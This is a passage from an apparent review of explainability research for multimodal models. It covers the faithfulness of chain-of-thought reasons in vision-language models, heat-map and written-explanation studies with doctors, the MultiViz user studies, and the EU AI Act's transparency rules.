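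A list of active features doesn't explain an interaction, however, because the autoencoder describes the state of one layer as a sum of features, while the interaction may arise when later layers combine them. According to *NeuronEye* (2026), two earlier steering methods, SAVE and SSL, suppress the same features linked to hallucination whatever the user asks. NeuronEye instead uses the question to choose which groups of visual features to activate, and in which patches of the image.

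Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoPID*, tested a related intervention that needs no autoencoder or retraining. They find the main directions in which image tokens vary, exclude those shared with text tokens, and amplify the image tokens along the remaining directions while the model runs. Across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 53.8%.

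The gain shows that these directions affect the answers, but not that the model uses them independently of the text, because later layers can combine the amplified features with the question. Kim and colleagues' version of PID also differs from the standard one. They measure information separately in each set of directions, so the parts need not satisfy the PID equations. They define synergy as the information lost from one set of directions when they pair the text with the wrong images, but an image that only provides evidence separate from the text could also cause this loss.

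### Closed models

Copying states between runs, blocking attention and training a sparse autoencoder all require access to a model's internal states. For closed frontier models, researchers outside the companies that own them don't have that access. They can show that such a model describes an image nobody sent, as the *Mirage* study did, but they can't trace how the network produced the description.

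Results from open models may carry over to closed ones to some extent. Salazar and colleagues reproduced their main findings in two other model families and in versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. But even a single model switched to a different route when the prompt listed the answers, so the routes in a closed model could differ from those in open ones.

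## Written reasons and studies with the people who read them

People who use a closed model can't trace its internal states, but they can ask it for its reasons. A written reason may be false and still persuade the reader to trust a wrong answer. Even a faithful explanation may be useless if the reader can't tell from it whether the answer is right. Researchers can detect a false reason by changing the input and checking whether the reason fits the model's behaviour, but they have to test explanations with readers to find out whether they help or mislead.

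### A network trained to justify answers

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that justifies its answers with a sentence and a highlighted region of the image. One network answers a question about a photograph, using an attention map to weight parts of the image. A second network receives the image, the question and the answer, computes its own attention map and writes a sentence based on it. Training rewards the second network for matching the justifications people wrote for the same answers, but not for describing how the first network reached its answer.

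Park and colleagues also asked people to outline the evidence in each image, and compared the outlines with both attention maps. For questions about photographs, the rank correlation was 0.22 for the answering map and 0.34 for the explaining map. For recognising activities, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.39. Park and colleagues present the explaining map's higher correlations as an improvement in pointing to the evidence. The difference also means that the two maps aren't the same, so the explaining map can't be showing what the answering network attended to. An earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), acknowledged that a model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision.

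Readers did learn something from the explanations. Park and colleagues showed people the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, and asked whether the system had answered correctly. It had in half the cases, so guessing would give 50%:

| Explanation shown | Questions about photographs | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and highlighted region | 70.0% | 80.5% |

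An unfaithful explanation can score well on this test, because the second network writes its sentence to fit whatever answer it receives. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the sentence mentions a vacuum cleaner, the reader can tell what the system answered and that it was wrong, without learning why it gave that answer.

### Whether stated reasons match the use of the image

Current vision-language models write their own reasons, often before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The *Mirage* study found that this reasoning can describe an image the model never received. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines the reasons models give when they do have an image.

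They used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph, which gave 5,307 pairs of images. Eight open models then answered the same question about both images in a pair. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, taking half the sum of the absolute changes. If "yes" falls from 80% to 30% and "no" rises from 20% to 70%, the shift is 0.5. A separate language model checked whether the stated reasons mentioned the removed object. If the reasons are faithful, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The table gives the correlation between shift and mention, averaged over the eight models:

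| Order | Questions about photographs | Judging statements about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then reasons | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reasons first, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

These correlations are weak, with 0.303 accounting for about 9% of the variation and 0.129 for less than 2%. Even faithful reasons would not produce a correlation of 1, because a mention is either present or absent while the shift varies by degree. The standard is also lenient, since "there is a backpack on the bench" counts as a mention even if the model draws no conclusion from the backpack.

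Reasons written after the answer did better, which is surprising because they can't have influenced it. The researchers conclude that these reasons are more faithful by their measure, but the difference may have another cause. In one control, they had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything, and tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these copies. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first. Removing an object added about 0.06 to the shift in both cases. A model that reasons first writes new reasoning for each image, so a trivial change in the image may alter the wording and then the answer. This extra variation would lower the correlation even if the reasons were equally faithful.

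The researchers also used a pass-or-fail score, on which a model fails only if its top answer changes and its reasons don't mention the removed object. Average scores were high, from 0.895 to 0.951. But among the 500 control images, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's top answer only 9.4% of the time when it answered first, so it would have scored about 0.906 even if it had never mentioned the object.

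*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test on chest X-rays. The researchers altered the text or the image, for instance by adding a cue that could bias the answer, and scored six models on attribution, meaning how well their explanations identified what had influenced the answer. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source ones 1.4%, although some open-source models answered just as accurately. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. The scoring was automatic, but on attribution it agreed well with four radiologists (a rank correlation of 0.670). Moll and colleagues warn that a model can acknowledge a cue without basing its reasoning on the X-ray.

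Including images in the reasoning may not solve the problem. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models that reason in both text and images largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning.

### When written reasons mislead doctors

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues studied how written reasons affect readers. In their study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with the help of an AI diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The same network made all the diagnoses, although participants believed they were using four different systems. The network received only the X-ray, so the study compares forms of explanation but doesn't test ways of explaining fusion.

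Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only a written reason than with both a written reason and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with only a heat map. On average, they still ranked the system with written reasons first and the one with heat maps last, below the system that gave no explanation. They also thought the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote reasons.

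Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, not whether it was faithful. When an accurate written explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation, so better descriptions can make a system's mistakes harder to catch.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that the combination of heat map and text is the most useful explanation. Its advantage appeared when a correct diagnosis came with a good explanation or a wrong diagnosis came with a poor one, and in those cases participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. But a doctor can't identify those cases without already knowing the correct diagnosis, and accuracy tended to fall in the remaining cases. Participants also took longer, averaging 43.1 seconds per case with both explanations and 36.0 with none.

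### Predicting a model's answers with MultiViz

None of these studies tested whether people benefit from seeing interactions between modalities. The user studies in *MultiViz* did, by giving different groups progressively more of its displays. Fifteen people took part in the main experiment, three for each version. They had to predict a model's output for 20 examples per dataset, whether or not that output was correct:

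| Displays available | Questions about images | Film genres | Sentiment in video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| + cross-modal interactions | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| + inputs that activate internal features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| + other examples that activate the same features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| + weights of the features in the prediction | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

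The interaction display raised accuracy on all three datasets, but the gains are uncertain. With three people judging 20 examples each, a gain of ten percentage points is six judgements out of 60. Different people used each version, so one unusually good participant could produce that gain. The drop from 65.0% to 61.7% is only two judgements. In a larger test of the full set of displays, people predicted 80% of the answers to 100 questions about images.

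The other examples helped most with sentiment, where accuracy rose to 100%, but they may partly have revealed the answer. If the features that favour "positive" are also active in a series of cheerful clips, a person can guess "positive" without knowing how the model combined the words with the speaker's face. As in the experiment by Park and colleagues, a correct prediction doesn't show that the person understood what caused the output.

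Two further experiments measured confidence and agreement. Fifteen people named the concepts that internal features seemed to represent, and ten classified a model's errors as failures to perceive one modality, to connect the modalities or to make the final prediction. For errors on questions about images, the displays raised average confidence from 2.15 to 4.21 out of 5. Agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody knew the correct classifications, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, and people may agree because they have seen the same misleading display.

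In a debugging exercise, three people used the displays to examine the errors of LXMERT, the model in Hessel and Lee's tests, and noticed that two internal features involved in many errors concerned colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the examples where "blue" was either the correct answer or the answer it gave. The researchers then found that a bug in a widely used copy of the software swapped the red and blue channels of the images.

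This is the best evidence that the displays are useful, because the researchers could check the result against the code. The displays led people to the right concept, but they misidentified the stage where the fault occurred. *MultiViz* says the displays located it in the final prediction and not in perception. However, the swapped colours entered the image encoder at the start, so the fault was in perception.

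### Heat maps for several kinds of brain scan

In medicine, a reader may need to know which source a model relied on as well as where in that source it found the evidence. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 heat-map methods on a network that grades gliomas from four kinds of MRI scan, each treated as a separate modality. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of reading time on T1C, a scan taken with a contrast agent.

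Jin and colleagues blanked out scans in different combinations and used the changes in accuracy to calculate each scan's Shapley value. They then compared the ranking of scans by Shapley value with the ranking by total heat-map brightness for each of 16 heat-map methods. Three methods produced the same map for all four scans, so they couldn't show which one mattered. For the other 13, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. They conclude that most methods identified the important scans correctly, although the results varied widely from case to case.

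The maps did much worse at showing the right part of a scan. Jin and colleagues generated artificial scans in which the tumour's shape always indicated its grade on T1C, but did so only 70% of the time on another scan, FLAIR. The trained network relied entirely on T1C, so a faithful map of the T1C scan should have highlighted the tumour. The best method put only 49% of the map's weight there, and 14 of the 16 methods put less than a quarter there.

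Doctors can also infer whether a lesion contains fat, blood or fluid by combining its signals from different scans. A separate map for each scan can't show this interaction, however faithful the maps are.

Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, then rated how well the maps matched their own judgement. They barely agreed with one another (0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). They tended to assume that a map faithfully showed how the model had decided, and to accept or reject the model's prediction according to how sensible the map looked. This is risky because, on Jin and colleagues' measure of plausibility, the scores of maps for correct and incorrect predictions overlapped so much that a doctor could not reliably use them to spot errors.

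In a larger study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested whether a heat map improves decisions. They enrolled 35 neurosurgeons, 29 of whom completed the task. For each of 25 patients, the surgeons graded the tumour without AI help, then again after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. It then rose to 88.5% with the heat map, but chance could easily explain that further increase (p = 0.35).

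The AI was 88.0% accurate on these patients and made only three mistakes. The doctors changed their minds only when they disagreed with it, so their decisions became more like the AI's. To do clearly better than the AI, they would have had to recognise its mistakes, and with only three, the heat maps had few chances to help. Jin and colleagues also blame the maps, which highlighted regions without describing any clinical feature or giving a reason. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad as the most truthful of the 16 methods for this network, although it had put only 3% of its weight on the tumour in the artificial T1C scans of 2022.

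### How little evidence there is from readers

Few studies test explanations with the people who read them. Giovannoni and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 155 publications from 2018 to 2025 and found that human evaluation remained limited, even though healthcare accounted for 48% of the applications. Jin, Li and Hamarneh counted 102 medical imaging papers that proposed or applied explanation methods. Only 8% tested the explanations with physicians, and 5% combined such a test with computational measures. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, a systematic review, found very few articles that included feedback from medical experts.

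Rüffer and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of capturing how combined inputs affect a prediction from the problem of choosing which modalities, which relationships between them and how much detail to show. This literature often treats the two as one. A complete grid of 3,920 scores for pairs of patches and words might capture the combined effects but leave the reader to work out what to focus on. Rüffer and colleagues sort existing methods into four groups by the cross-modal information they convey, and use cognitive psychology to suggest how each group affects the way people connect causes and select explanations. They offer these suggestions as conjectures to guide future research.

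None of the six neurosurgeons in the 2022 study said they would check a heat map to meet a legal requirement. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, but the Act doesn't prescribe heat maps or any other method. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. For certain uses, such as decisions about credit, Article 86 also gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
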